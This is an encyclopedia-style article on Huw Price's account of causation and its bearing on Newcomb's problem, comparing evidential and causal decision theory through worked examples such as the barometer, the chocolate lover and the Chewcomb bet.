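# Huw Price on causation, evidence and Newcomb's problem

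## Newcomb's problem and the two decision theories

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice in which two plausible decision rules lead to opposite acts. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. It became the standard test case in the dispute between evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). EDT is the rule to choose the act whose performance would be the best news, and CDT is the rule to choose the act expected to bring about the best results, ignoring what the act merely indicates. Huw Price holds that the dispute rests on a misunderstanding of causation. On his account, people have the idea of causation because they have to decide what to do. Roughly, A causes B when choosing A would count, for the person choosing, as evidence of B. If that is right, the two rules need not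 conflict.

Price has held chairs in Sydney, Edinburgh and Cambridge, and has written on causation, time, physics and truth. He develops his argument about causation, evidence and Newcomb's problem in six of the works listed in his curriculum vitae (2022): "Against Causal Decision Theory" (1986), "Agency and Probabilistic Causality" (1991), "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993, with Peter Menzies), "Causal Perspectivalism" (2007), "Causation, Chance, and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence" (2012) and "'Click!' Bait for Causalists" (2018, with Yang Liu).

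### The two boxes

*Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011), the preprint of the 2012 article, presents Newcomb's problem with God and Satan as characters. God offers the chooser the contents of an opaque box. The chooser may also take $1,000 from a transparent box beside it. Satan has already decided what to put in the opaque box, based on his prediction of the choice. He put in $1,000,000 if he expected the chooser to leave the $1,000, and nothing if he expected the chooser to take it. His predictions are right about 99% of the time, and the chooser knows all of this. The table gives the payoffs, with the probability of each, given the act, in brackets.

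| | Million in the opaque box | Nothing in the opaque box |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 (0.99) | $0 (0.01) |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 (0.01) | $1,000 (0.99) |

Taking both boxes looks obviously right when the payoffs are compared column by column. The chooser gets $1,000 instead of nothing if the opaque box is empty, and $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is full. In decision theory, one act dominates another when it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some, so taking both boxes dominates taking one.

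Dominance reasoning can fail, however. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will have more fun by not studying, whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying. Dominance reasoning applies only where the states are independent of the acts, and the chapter distinguishes two kinds of independence. States are *probabilistically* independent of the acts if their probabilities are the same whichever act we suppose, and *causally* independent if the acts have no influence on them. Neither kind holds for the student, and everyone agrees that she should study. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box seem to be causally independent of the choice but depend on it probabilistically, so a theory of choice has to specify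 which kind of independence dominance reasoning requires.

### The two formulas

EDT and CDT both assess an act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by a probability and adding up the products. The total is the act's expected utility, and the rational act is the one with the highest total. The two theories differ over which probability to use.

EDT uses the chooser's credence (a degree of belief, between 0 and 1) in each outcome on the supposition that the act takes place. Write v(O) for the value of an outcome O, P(O | A) for the credence in O given the act A, and Σ for a sum over all the outcomes. Then:

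V(A) = Σ v(O) × P(O | A)

V measures how welcome it would be to learn that one is going to do A. If dollars measure value, Price's figures give:

V(one box) = ($0 × 0.01) + ($1,000,000 × 0.99) = $990,000

V(both boxes) = ($1,000 × 0.99) + ($1,001,000 × 0.01) = $11,000

So EDT favours one box by a wide margin. It would still favour one box if Satan's predictions were only slightly better than chance. If he is right with probability p whichever act the chooser picks, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p and taking both has an expected value of $1,001,000 − ($1,000,000 × p), so one box is better when p exceeds 0.5005.

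CDT replaces P(O | A) with a causal probability, written here as Pc(O | A). It reflects what the chooser thinks the act would influence, and it differs from the plain probability of O only where O depends causally on A:

U(A) = Σ v(O) × Pc(O | A)

Satan filled the box, or left it empty, before the choice. Assuming that the choice cannot reach back and alter what he did, the causal probability that the box is empty is the same for both acts. Call it α. Then:

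U(one box) = ($0 × α) + ($1,000,000 × (1 − α))

U(both boxes) = ($1,000 × α) + ($1,001,000 × (1 − α)) = $1,000 + U(one box)

The expected payoff from taking both boxes is exactly $1,000 higher than from taking one, whatever α is. A chooser who thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty expects $500,000 from one box and $501,000 from both. A chooser who is 99% sure that it is empty expects $10,000 from one box and $11,000 from both.

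Causal decision theorists have defined the causal probability in several ways. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability of a conditional, such as "if I were to take one box, it would contain the million". Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a full theory based on this idea in 1978. In 1981 Lewis instead included the causal relations in the states of the world. Each state in his version is a "dependency hypothesis" K, a complete account of how the things the chooser cares about do and do not depend causally on the act. The expected utility of an act A is then Σ P(K) × V(A & K), where P(K) is the chooser's credence in K before supposing any act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* treats these versions as equivalent wherever their background assumptions hold, and in Newcomb's problem they all favour taking both boxes.

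Lewis found the case for taking both boxes conclusive because the chooser will get the million, or not, regardless of whether he takes the thousand, so declining the thousand only forfeits it. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice is better. The friend will signal to take both boxes whether or not the million is there. The chooser can work this out without receiving the signal, and it seems perverse to go against advice that a well-informed friend would certainly give.

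One-boxers reply that a choice has to be based on what the chooser knows, which is that taking one box almost always goes with getting a million and taking two with getting a thousand. They add that people who take one box end up richer, which two-boxers accept but explain differently. Lewis judged the debate "hopelessly deadlocked" in 1981, and philosophers have reached no consensus since.

### Barometers and storms

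The disagreement over the boxes is one instance of a wider difficulty with spurious correlations, which are correlations between two events that do not come from one causing the other. For example, a storm often follows a fall in a barometer, but the barometer does not cause the storm. A drop in air pressure causes both. The correlation is real, so a falling barometer is evidence of a storm, and a sailor would be foolish to ignore it. The correlation is misleading only when someone treats it as a means of producing storms, because pushing the needle down by hand does not bring one about.

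Invented figures can illustrate such a correlation. Suppose that the pressure is low on 20 days out of 100. On those days the needle falls 90% of the time and a storm comes 80% of the time. On the other 80 days each happens 5% of the time. Suppose also that on days with the same pressure the needle and the weather vary independently. Over all 100 days, a storm then follows about 66% of the falls, but comes on only about 7% of the days without one. On the low-pressure days alone, the chance of a storm is 80% whether or not the needle fell, and on the other days it is 5% either way, so once the pressure is known, the needle gives no further information about the storm. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who introduced the term in a 1956 book, described the pressure as *screening off* the needle from the storm. In symbols, C screens off A from E when P(E | A & C) = P(E | C).

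Critics press such cases against EDT. A farmer in a drought might know how often storms follow a fall in the barometer needle but know nothing of air pressure. If the farmer puts those frequencies into the formula for V, pushing the needle down seems an excellent choice. Newcomb's problem has the same structure on one natural way of completing the story, in which an earlier state of the chooser's mind leads both to the choice and, because Satan observes that state, to the prediction. The medical versions, in which a single gene disposes people to both a habit and a disease, also have this structure. CDT's supporters conclude that a rational chooser must distinguish correlations that arise because the act causes the outcome from those that do not, and that EDT has no way to do this.

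By itself, screening off only partly helps EDT. If the chooser could look into the opaque box, the choice would provide no further evidence about its contents, and the formula for V would favour taking both boxes, as the formula for U does. But the chooser cannot look, and EDT uses the chooser's actual credences, so a fact that would screen off the correlation makes no difference if the chooser does not know it.

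A second project met the same obstacle, and this one had nothing to do with advice about choosing. For much of the later twentieth century philosophers hoped to define causation by means of probability. The simplest proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) sets out, is that C is a cause of E just in case

P(E | C) > P(E | not-C)

Defining a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect allows smoking to count as a cause of lung cancer, even though many smokers never get it. A definition that required an unbroken regularity would exclude smoking. But a falling barometer also raises the probability of a storm, so the probabilistic definition wrongly counts it as a cause. The definition also cannot distinguish cause from effect, because if C raises the probability of E, then E raises the probability of C.

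Reichenbach's repair was to add two conditions. The cause must come before the effect, and no event at or before the time of the cause may screen off one from the other. The second condition rules out the barometer as a cause, because the air pressure screens it off. The first condition is more awkward, because it stipulates that causes come before their effects, which we might want a theory of causation to explain. It also settles by definition a question that matters for Newcomb's problem, whether the choice could affect what Satan did earlier.

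Other philosophers concluded that probabilities were the wrong starting point. In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, Nancy Cartwright (1979) distinguished causal laws from laws of association, which state how often two things occur together. She argued that agents need causal laws, because only these separate an effective strategy for getting something from an ineffective one. In *Two Bits of Noûs From 1979*, the slides for a joint talk, Ismael and Price (2006) point out that this closely parallels the case for CDT. Spurious associations mislead anyone who acts on them, and the remedy in both arguments is to bring in causation as something over and above the associations.

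Price starts from this double difficulty. In the abstract of "Agency and Probabilistic Causality" on PhilArchive, he notes that spurious correlations are a problem for probabilistic accounts of causation and are also central to the case for CDT. He then proposes to apply the best available defence of EDT to the theory of causation. If it works, the same defence would save both EDT and a probabilistic account of causation, but Price would lose both if EDT really does license pushing barometer needles.

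### Which comes first

Nearly all one-boxers and two-boxers accept that causation and practical reasoning normally go together. In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) say roughly that A is a cause of B exactly when someone who wanted B would be rational, all else equal, to bring about A as a means to it. They then ask whether the causal connection between A and B makes it rational to do A for the sake of B, or whether A counts as a cause of B because doing A is a rational way to get B. The question has the same form as the one in Plato's *Euthyphro*, whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious or whether it is pious because they love it.

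Price and Liu call the first answer objectivism and the second subjectivism. Subjectivists in this sense hold that we can explain what causation is only by way of its role in rational decision. They do not hold that causal facts are matters of opinion, and they can accept that people make mistakes about what causes what. Price and Liu borrow the label "subjectivism" from Lewis, who took a similar view of chance. In earlier work, Price preferred to call the position "pragmatism".

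Most causal decision theorists assume objectivism. They treat the causal facts as fixed first and independently, and CDT as the rule that converts beliefs about those facts into decisions. A subjectivist can accept that the formula for U correctly describes how causal beliefs and rational choices fit together, but takes this connection to be part of what makes a belief a causal belief. In Newcomb's problem, the calculation in favour of taking two boxes relies on one premise that is not part of the story, that the choice has no causal influence on what is in the opaque box. An objectivist can defend this premise by pointing out that Satan acted first. For a subjectivist, whether the choice influences the contents depends on whether taking one box is a rational way of getting the million, which is what is in dispute.

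The objectivist has to explain why causation should govern decisions if its nature has nothing to do with deciding. The subjectivist needs an account of rational choice that does not mention causes, or the explanation of causation will be circular. EDT is the obvious candidate, because its formula contains only values and credences, but it can serve as that account only if it does not imply that the farmer should push the needle down.

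## From the agent's probabilities to causation

### The chocolate lover

Price tests EDT on a medical case in which the correlation is plainly spurious. In "Agency and Probabilistic Causality" (1991), doctors have discovered that a physical state makes people eat chocolate and later brings on a migraine, and that chocolate does not cause migraine. Eating chocolate is therefore a sign of a coming migraine, but giving it up would not prevent one. A chocolate lover who suffers from migraine should welcome the discovery and carry on eating chocolate.

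Daniel Dohrn, in *Egan and Agents*, puts figures on the case and calls the chocolate lover Coco. A migraine is worth −100 to Coco and the pleasure of chocolate is worth +1. The pre-migraine state always leads to a migraine, and Coco never gets one without it. His credence that he is in the state is 0.9 if he eats chocolate and 0.2 if he does not. The formula for V then gives:

V(eat) = (0.9 × −99) + (0.1 × 1) = −89

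V(abstain) = (0.2 × −100) + (0.8 × 0) = −20

So EDT seems to advise Coco to give up chocolate. CDT uses the same credence for both acts. If Coco's credence before choosing is 0.25, as Dohrn supposes, eating scores −24 and abstaining −25, and the difference is the value of the chocolate.

Price agrees that Coco should eat, but argues that EDT gives the same advice once Coco uses the right probabilities. The 0.2 figure describes people who do not eat chocolate, many of whom have no craving for it, which is evidence that they are not in the pre-migraine state. Coco would be abstaining for another reason, to avoid doing something associated with migraine. In the 1991 paper's words, this motive supplies "an alternative causal explanation of his decision to decline", and the state plays no part in that explanation. "Against Causal Decision Theory" (1986) appeals to the principle of total evidence,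 which requires probability judgements to take account of all the available relevant evidence. Since Coco knows why he would be abstaining, he needs the probability of the state among people who abstain for that reason, which the statistics do not supply.

Suppose that, with his reasons taken into account, the probability of the state is q whether he eats or not. Then V(eat) = 1 − 100q and V(abstain) = −100q, so eating is better by 1 whatever q is. With Dohrn's values, eating is still better if it raises the probability of the state by less than 0.01.

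An older defence of EDT, the Tickle Defence, reaches the same result differently. It assumes that the state influences Coco's choice by giving him an urge that he can feel before he chooses. Suppose that a quarter of people are in the state, and that 90% of them feel the urge, compared with 10% of everyone else. Someone who feels the urge then has a 75% chance of being in the state. If the state affects eating only through the urge, the urge screens off the state from the choice, and the chance remains 75% whether the person eats or abstains. Eating therefore scores −74 and abstaining −75.

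Jordan Howard Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* describes one group of replies on EDT's behalf, which argue that EDT gives the right answers "when properly applied by an ideal agent". Real people may not be ideal in this way. Lewis thought that people who dither or deceive themselves can learn things about themselves from acting that they would not have learned from any thought experiment. Price's reply seems to require less self-knowledge, because Coco has to know his reason for abstaining but does not have to detect a craving.

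Dohrn raises another problem for choosers who treat their own inclinations as evidence. Coco is inclined to abstain and infers that he is probably not in the state. Chocolate now looks harmless, so he becomes inclined to eat it, infers that he probably is in the state, and becomes inclined to abstain again. But this happens only if an inclination that Coco has reasoned himself into is as informative as an unreflective craving, and Price would deny that it is.

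### Unknown or equal

Dohrn is willing to grant that Coco would be an unusual abstainer. He objects that this leaves the probability of the state if Coco abstains unknown, which does not make it equal to the probability if he eats. As Dohrn reads the 1986 paper, Price thinks that Coco cannot assess the probability of the state given that he abstains to avoid bad news, and should therefore disregard the correlation and decide on what he does know, that he enjoys chocolate. Dohrn replies that only one of the two probabilities is unknown. If Coco eats, it is because he finds chocolate very attractive, and the state probably explains why. The probability of the state if he eats is therefore still 0.9, and eating is better only if the unknown probability is above 0.89. Coco's ignorance gives him no reason to think that it is.

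In his 1991 paper, Price also argues more directly that Coco cannot deliberate using the belief that eating goes with the state *whatever* his reasons for eating or not eating. Coco has to assume that "it is up to him whether he eats" and that his decision will depend on his beliefs and desires. Dohrn answers that the state can work through those desires by making chocolate more enjoyable, which gives a perfectly rational Coco more reason to eat it. His choice is then free in Price's sense and is still evidence of the state.

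Price could close this gap by assuming that Coco already knows how strong his desires are, so that his choice reveals nothing new about them. But this is very nearly the assumption behind the Tickle Defence, and Lewis's doubts about self-knowledge would apply to it too.

Dohrn's own solution has Coco use "fictive" credences, which he adopts only for this decision and sets equal for the two acts. By default they are the average of 0.9 and 0.2, 0.55. Eating then scores −54 and abstaining −55. Dohrn says Coco is entitled to do this because he knows that eating has no causal influence on whether he is in the state. Price cannot adopt this solution, because he wants to explain causal beliefs through the probabilities people use in deciding, and here a causal belief determines those probabilities.

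Dohrn also argues that Price's reply threatens good advice that EDT gives. In a case from the philosopher Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Egan thinks that Paul should not press it, and most people seem to agree. If dying counts as −100, a world without psychopaths as +20 and leaving things alone as 0, Paul should press the button if his credence that he is a psychopath is below one in six. His credence starts out low, so he will press if he disregards the correlation between pressing and being a psychopath, as Coco disregards the correlation in his own case.

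Dohrn's remedy keeps the correlation for the act of pressing. Someone who presses is probably a psychopath and will probably die, but someone who refrains is safe, whatever their reason. This gives the right result for Paul, but it also keeps Coco's 0.9, so the gap in Price's argument remains. Dohrn adds that Price's diagnosis does not apply to the original Newcomb problem, because everyone who takes only one box can be expected to have the same motive, which is to get the good news that comes with it.

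### Agent probability

The same reasoning leads Price from decision to causation. Henning Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, sets out the version that Price published with Peter Menzies in "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993). The *agent probability* of B given A, written P_A(B), is the probability of B on the supposition that A is the free act of an agent. A is a means to B when

P_A(B) > P_not-A(B)

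and, for events that agents can bring about, being a means to B is what makes A a cause of B. The inequality has the same form as the simple probabilistic definition of a cause. Only the kind of probability has changed. In his 2012 article, Price uses the term "agentive conditional probability" and proposes, under the name EviCausalism, that causal dependence is expert guidance on these probabilities.

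Supposing that an act is free is meant to remove spurious causes. According to the 1991 paper, bringing in an agent amounts to assuming "an independent causal history" for A, and the correlations that survive this assumption count as causal. In the earlier invented weather figures, storms were far more common on days when the barometer needle fell. If the farmer pushes the needle down, it falls because of his decision, not because of the air pressure. If he cannot tell what the pressure is, he is no more likely to push the needle on a low-pressure day than on any other. The probability of a storm is then 20%, the average over all 100 days, whether he pushes or not. Pushing the needle is not a means to a storm, so it does not count as a cause of one.

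Agent probabilities also distinguish causes from effects, which ordinary probabilities could not do. In Strandin's example, seeing someone go into a doctor's office is a reason to think that the person is ill, because illness leads people to see doctors, but deciding to stay away is no reason to think oneself healthy. Illness and a visit ordinarily raise each other's probability. When the visit is a free act, it no longer raises the probability of illness.

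Menzies agreed with Price about the link between agency and causation but rejected EDT. A philosopher can therefore accept agent probabilities without accepting EDT. That philosopher then needs another account of why people should choose by those probabilities, and the account cannot start from causal beliefs.

### Circularity

To bring something about is to cause it, so an account of causation in terms of what agents bring about looks circular. Menzies and Price answered by comparing causation with colour. One theory of colour defines a red thing as one that looks red to normal observers in standard conditions. The definition contains the word "red", but a child can learn what looking red is from samples, without a definition. Similarly, people know from early childhood what it is to achieve one thing by doing another, because they have done it.

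Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, thinks that this reply works for some questions but not others. Agency is a bad answer to the question of what a world must contain for there to be causation, since agency is itself a case of causation. Price compares this answer to explaining bricks as things made from a special kind of brick. He now prefers to ask how creatures like us came to use causal concepts. To answer this, a theorist can describe our ancestors' actions in causal terms without circularity, because our ancestors only had to be agents, not to think of themselves as agents.

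The philosopher of science James Woodward gives a different counterexample to the theory. An experimenter gives patients a drug that has no effect on their illness, but they recover more often because of the placebo effect. Taking the drug is correlated with recovery, even when the experimenter freely decides who gets it, yet the drug does not cause recovery. Woodward concludes that causation has to do with *interventions*, not free acts. An intervention on A is a change in A that can affect B only through A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an intervention has no essential connection with human action. The definition of an intervention openly uses causal terms, and Woodward does not try to reduce causation to anything else.

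Price accepts the point about placebos and replies that judgements of colour need correcting too. In a story by Wilfrid Sellars, a man who works in a tie shop learns that unusual lighting makes colours look different and revises his judgements accordingly. Similarly, people start by treating whatever follows their free actions as an effect of those actions and learn when to make exceptions.

This reply creates a problem, because if P_A(B) > P_not-A(B) is only a first indication that A causes B, the inequality does not define causation. Strandin presents the problem as a dilemma for theories of this type, including Woodward's. Their conditions, as usually stated, are not sufficient for causation, and the additions that would make them sufficient also make them circular.

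The placebo case only slightly weakens the link between causation and deciding. Handing out the pills helps the patients recover, so it is a good means to recovery. The inequality fails only to show which part of the treatment helped. A second example of Woodward's, which Price also quotes, poses a bigger problem. The patients' health subconsciously influences an experimenter's decisions about who gets the drug. Each decision is voluntary but correlated with an independent cause of recovery. As in Coco's case, something the chooser is unaware of affects the choice. Agent probabilities are reliable only when voluntary actions are independent of such influences, and people cannot always tell whether they are.

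### Causes out of reach

Friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, though nobody could have used it to produce one. Menzies and Price first considered saying that friction is a cause because an agent who *could* move the plates would thereby produce earthquakes. They rejected this because such conditionals can give the wrong result. For example, the pigment rhodopsin has the kind of surface that looks yellow, but light changes it so that it looks red. They proposed instead that two events are also causally related if their situation closely resembles, in its intrinsic and non-causal features, another in which one event is a means to the other. The friction and the earthquake meet this condition because their situation resembles simulations that seismologists can control.

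Woodward doubts that anyone can specify the right resemblance without mentioning causes. Small models often behave differently from the large systems they imitate, because processes that hardly matter in the model become important at full size. A good model has the same causal processes as the system it imitates. Price answers that Woodward also believes in causes inside the sun and in distant galaxies, and that an agency theorist can use whatever principles support those beliefs. This answer works if the aim is to explain how people extend a causal concept they already have. But it does not rescue the 1993 definition, which, unlike Woodward's account, required the resemblance to be non-causal.

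Shyane Siriwardena, in *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse*, argues that the theory also has trouble with claims about what caused what on a particular occasion, and that agency therefore cannot account for all our causal talk. Poison, for example, is an effective means of killing someone, but a man who has swallowed it may be run over by a bus before it takes effect. The poison raised the probability of his death but did not cause it. A theory built around decisions seems better suited to working out what to do than to explaining what happened. This difficulty matters less for Newcomb's problem, where the chooser has to judge a means in advance.

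### Dependence on human beings

Menzies and Price again used the comparison with colour to answer the objection that, if causation depends on agency, nothing caused anything before there were agents. Sunsets were red before anyone could see them, because in calling them red we apply our present standards to the past. Only the concept of red depends on human beings. They also thought that agents with different powers from ours would recognise the same causal relations, and that only beings who could not act at all, such as intelligent trees, would have no idea of causation.

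Woodward still finds such views too subjective. He says it would be "bizarre and magical" to suppose that our abilities or interests create the connections between means and ends. He also asks why evolution would have equipped animals to distinguish causes from correlations if the world contained only correlations. Price denies that our interests create anything, and answers the second point by comparing the idea of a cause to the ideas of "here" and "there". No map of the world marks one place as "here", but a creature that has to find its way around needs to know where it is on the map. Similarly, Price thinks the idea of a cause is useful to a creature that has to act.

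Price also argues that Woodward's own theory contains some of this dependence. When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, nobody blames a stranger in a distant city, although the patient would have lived if the stranger had arrived with the drugs. Woodward accepts that we ignore the stranger because we don't take such a visit seriously as a possibility, and that this judgement depends partly on our interests. Price takes this as an everyday example of people with different viewpoints making different causal judgements without anyone being mistaken.

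### The direction of causation

Price later came to think that he and Menzies were wrong about agents with different powers. Price (2005), in *Causal Perspectivalism*, the preprint of the 2007 chapter, argues that causal concepts depend on the viewpoint of someone deliberating, and that this is hard to notice because we all share that viewpoint. The most striking example is the direction of causation. Fundamental physics does little to explain why causes come before their effects because, as Alison Fernandes notes in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, its laws operate in both temporal directions in the respects that matter.

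Price's explanation starts from what any deliberator has to assume. She treats some matters as up to her, either directly, like moving her hand, or indirectly, like turning on a light, and everything else as fixed for the purposes of the decision. She must treat as fixed whatever she knows or could find out before choosing, because she cannot regard the same thing both as information for her decision and as something the decision will settle.

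Before they choose, human beings can find out a great deal about the past from memory and records, but much less about the future. So we hold the past fixed and ask what difference each option would make later. The agent probability of an earlier event is then the same for every option, so by Price's test our acts are not causes of earlier events. Price can therefore explain why a cause normally comes before its effect, whereas a probabilistic definition of causation can simply stipulate that it does. His explanation requires a deliberator to hold fixed the events that she could find out about before choosing, but leaves open whether she must also hold fixed past events that she could not find out about.

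Price then imagines agents who live in a region of the universe where entropy increases towards what we call the past, and who remember what we call the future. They would hold fixed what we try to influence, and regard what we call effects as causes. Price compares the disagreement to one about who is a foreigner. People on each side of a border apply the word to those on the other side, and neither group is wrong. Foreigners are real, and there are facts to discover about where they live, but being foreign is less objective than it seems to someone who has never travelled.

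Price adds a case in which the ambiguity affects us. Suppose we could reach a distant region only through two wormholes, and clocks sent through one came out running in the opposite temporal direction from clocks sent through the other. What we could bring about there, and by what means, would depend on which wormhole we used. He sees no further fact about which way causation runs in that region.

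Critics disagree about how much of this to accept. In *How do causes depend on us?*, Jenann Ismael (2016) agrees that Price's view contains an insight but finds a crucial difference between causation and his main examples of perspectival concepts. Price objects that Ismael's account of the direction of practical reasoning leaves out why we cannot affect the past, and that only the asymmetry of agents themselves can explain this. Jason DeWitt argues that Price's case for perspectivalism rests on an unacceptable premise. DeWitt proposes instead that human concerns help us pick out causes, but that the causal relation itself does not depend on anyone's perspective. In *Causation*, Michael Tooley (2025) opposes the whole approach and argues that no account of causation in non-causal terms will succeed.

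David Papineau reverses Price's order of explanation. His paper *Can We Reduce Causal Direction to Probabilities?* begins with the "fork asymmetry". Two effects of a common cause are usually correlated, as the barometer and the storm are, but two causes of a common effect usually are not. Papineau uses this pattern to analyse the direction of causation and then to explain agency. Price rejects the analysis and uses agency to explain both the direction of causation and the pattern. If Papineau is right, a deliberator's viewpoint reflects a causal direction that was already there, and the objectivist can explain why we deliberate towards the future. Price's imagined agents do not show which view is correct, because a reversal of entropy might also reverse the fork asymmetry, and both philosophers could then expect those agents to see causation running the other way.

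## The comparison with chance

In his 2012 article, Price argues for the link between causation and deciding by comparing causation with chance. His main target is David Lewis, who explained chance through its role in guiding belief but did not explain causation through its role in guiding choice. Price thinks this puts Lewis's views in conflict with each other, and that treating causation as Lewis treated chance would resolve the conflict.

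### The Principal Principle

Chance in this sense is objective probability, a feature of the world, such as a fair coin's 50% chance of landing heads. Lewis's Principal Principle, which he introduced in 1980, says roughly that someone who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance. Price and Liu quote the exact version, which includes a proviso. Let X be the proposition that the chance of heads, at a given time, is x. Let E be any further evidence that is "admissible" at that time, and let C be a reasonable person's initial credences. Then:

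C(heads | X & E) = x

The proviso excludes evidence about the outcome of a chance event that does not come through the event's chance. Suppose a trustworthy crystal ball shows that a fair coin will land tails. The chance of heads is still 50%, but it would be foolish to bet on heads at even odds. Lewis called such evidence inadmissible, meaning that the Principal Principle does not apply to someone who has it. He thought that this person should certainly use the evidence. He wrote that it would be an "obvious blunder" to have a credence of one half in heads after learning that a fair coin will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses. The philosopher Ned Hall adds that the crystal ball need not be genuine, as long as the person has good reason to trust it.

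The Principal Principle is also about action, because Lewis took a credence to be largely a disposition to act in the ways it makes reasonable. It is a rule for acting on beliefs about chance, much as CDT is a rule for acting on beliefs about causes. Lewis allowed exceptions to the Principal Principle but followed CDT in Newcomb's problem and took both boxes. Price asks why CDT should not have exceptions too.

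### The Chewcomb bet

Price's test case is the "Chewcomb" problem, short for "chancy Newcomb". God offers a bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $100, a correct bet on tails pays $50, and a losing bet costs nothing. Satan, who can see the future, truthfully adds that the coin lands tails about 99% of the time when the chooser bets, and about half the time otherwise. The table gives the expected winnings.

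| | Going by the chance | Going by Satan's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 × 0.5 = $50 | $100 × 0.01 = $1 |
| Bet on tails | $50 × 0.5 = $25 | $50 × 0.99 = $49.50 |

Satan serves as a crystal ball, so Lewis's view of inadmissible evidence seems to recommend betting on tails. Over 100 bets, someone who always bets on tails can expect about $4,950, and someone who always bets on heads about $100.

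Price makes CDT conflict with this advice by adding the option not to bet, which pays nothing. Nobody has a reason to take it, but it changes what the chooser learns from Satan. If she has to bet, his report gives her an unconditional credence of 0.99 in tails, but if she can decline, she learns only that tails is 99% likely *given that she bets*. Lewis insisted that CDT must use unconditional credences in the states of the world, because credences conditional on the act would count what the act merely indicates and turn CDT into EDT. According to Price, the only unconditional probability available is now 0.5, so CDT recommends heads.

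This creates a problem for each of three recommendations Lewis could make. If he recommends heads in both games, he ignores a crystal ball in the game where the chooser has to bet. If he recommends tails in both, he departs from CDT in the game where she can decline. If he recommends tails when she has to bet and heads when she can decline, then adding an option that nobody wants reverses her preference between the other two.

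Lewis knew that foreknowledge was awkward for CDT and set it aside. In 1981 he wrote that he had no firm views about such cases and found them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) quote his 1982 letter to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz about someone who could greatly improve his chance of surviving a coming battle by spending everything on armour. He has learned from the future that he will survive, but he hasn't learned whether he bought the armour. Lewis saw "excellent reasons both ways". Price finds it unsatisfactory to set these cases aside. Newcomb's problem is extraordinary too, and he asks why anyone should trust CDT there if its defenders won't apply it to other extraordinary cases.

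### How likely the chooser is to bet

The weak point in Price's argument is the figure of 0.5. He does not consider what follows if the chooser has some credence b that she will bet. Satan's report then gives her an unconditional credence in tails:

0.99b + 0.5(1 − b) = 0.5 + 0.49b

With this credence, CDT values the two bets as follows:

U(tails) = $50 × (0.5 + 0.49b) = $25 + $24.50b

U(heads) = $100 × (0.5 − 0.49b) = $50 − $49b

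Tails is better once b exceeds about 0.34. A chooser who is 90% sure that she will bet expects $47.05 from tails and $5.90 from heads. In the game where she has to bet, b is 1. Price's figure of 0.5 requires b to be 0, which would mean that she is certain to turn down a free bet. So CDT can recommend tails in both games without using credences conditional on the act, and Lewis avoids the three-way difficulty.

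CDT's advice now depends on how likely the chooser thinks she is to bet, which is odd. If she thinks she has only a 20% chance of betting, CDT values heads at $40.20 and tails at $29.90, so it recommends heads. But if she follows this advice, she will become confident that she will bet, and CDT will then recommend switching to tails. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow finds a similar dependence in the armour case. With Gallow's figures, CDT recommends buying the armour if the chooser's credence that he will buy it is above one in five, and otherwise recommends against it. Gallow considers this a fault in CDT, but an old one, because it also arises when someone has merely predicted the choice.

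Price could reply that b has no value, since he argues later in the article that people have no credences about their own acts while deliberating about them. But then the chooser has no unconditional credence in tails, and the Principal Principle cannot supply one of 0.5, because Satan's evidence is inadmissible. CDT would yield no recommendation. That would be a problem for Lewis, but it would result from a disputed claim about deliberation and have little to do with his trust in crystal balls.

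These calculations take the states of the world to be "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails". Lewis's own states for chancy cases specify only the chances, so the only state here is that the coin is fair. The expected utility of betting on tails is then V(bet on tails & the coin is fair). Price thinks that Lewis could defend calculating V from either the chance or Satan's evidence. Using Satan's evidence gives $49.50, but it counts the evidence that the act provides about the outcome, which Lewis wanted to exclude.

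Gallow argues that causal decision theorists should not rely on the chances here. Suppose a bet costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and a reliable oracle has announced tails. If they relied on the chance of heads, they would expect to gain $25 on average and take the bet despite the announcement, which Gallow agrees would be a terrible decision. Gallow would instead have them hold fixed everything that does not depend causally on the act, including how the coin will land. If it is going to land tails, it would do so whether or not anyone bet, so the bet loses $50. A causal decision theorist can therefore trust reliable predictions like the oracle's without adopting EDT.

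### The version with boxes

Price also describes the Chewcomb problem, which has the same payoffs and probabilities as Newcomb's. God offers the contents of an opaque box, to be collected tomorrow. The box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight and nothing if it lands heads. The chooser may also take $1,000 from a transparent box. Satan reports that the coin lands tails 99% of the time when people take one box, and heads 99% of the time when they take both. EDT again recommends taking only the opaque box. But the toss comes after the choice, so a two-boxer cannot argue that the money is already there or missing.

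CDT still recommends taking both boxes if the choice has no influence on the coin. The chooser's credence about her own act makes no difference this time, because taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability of tails.

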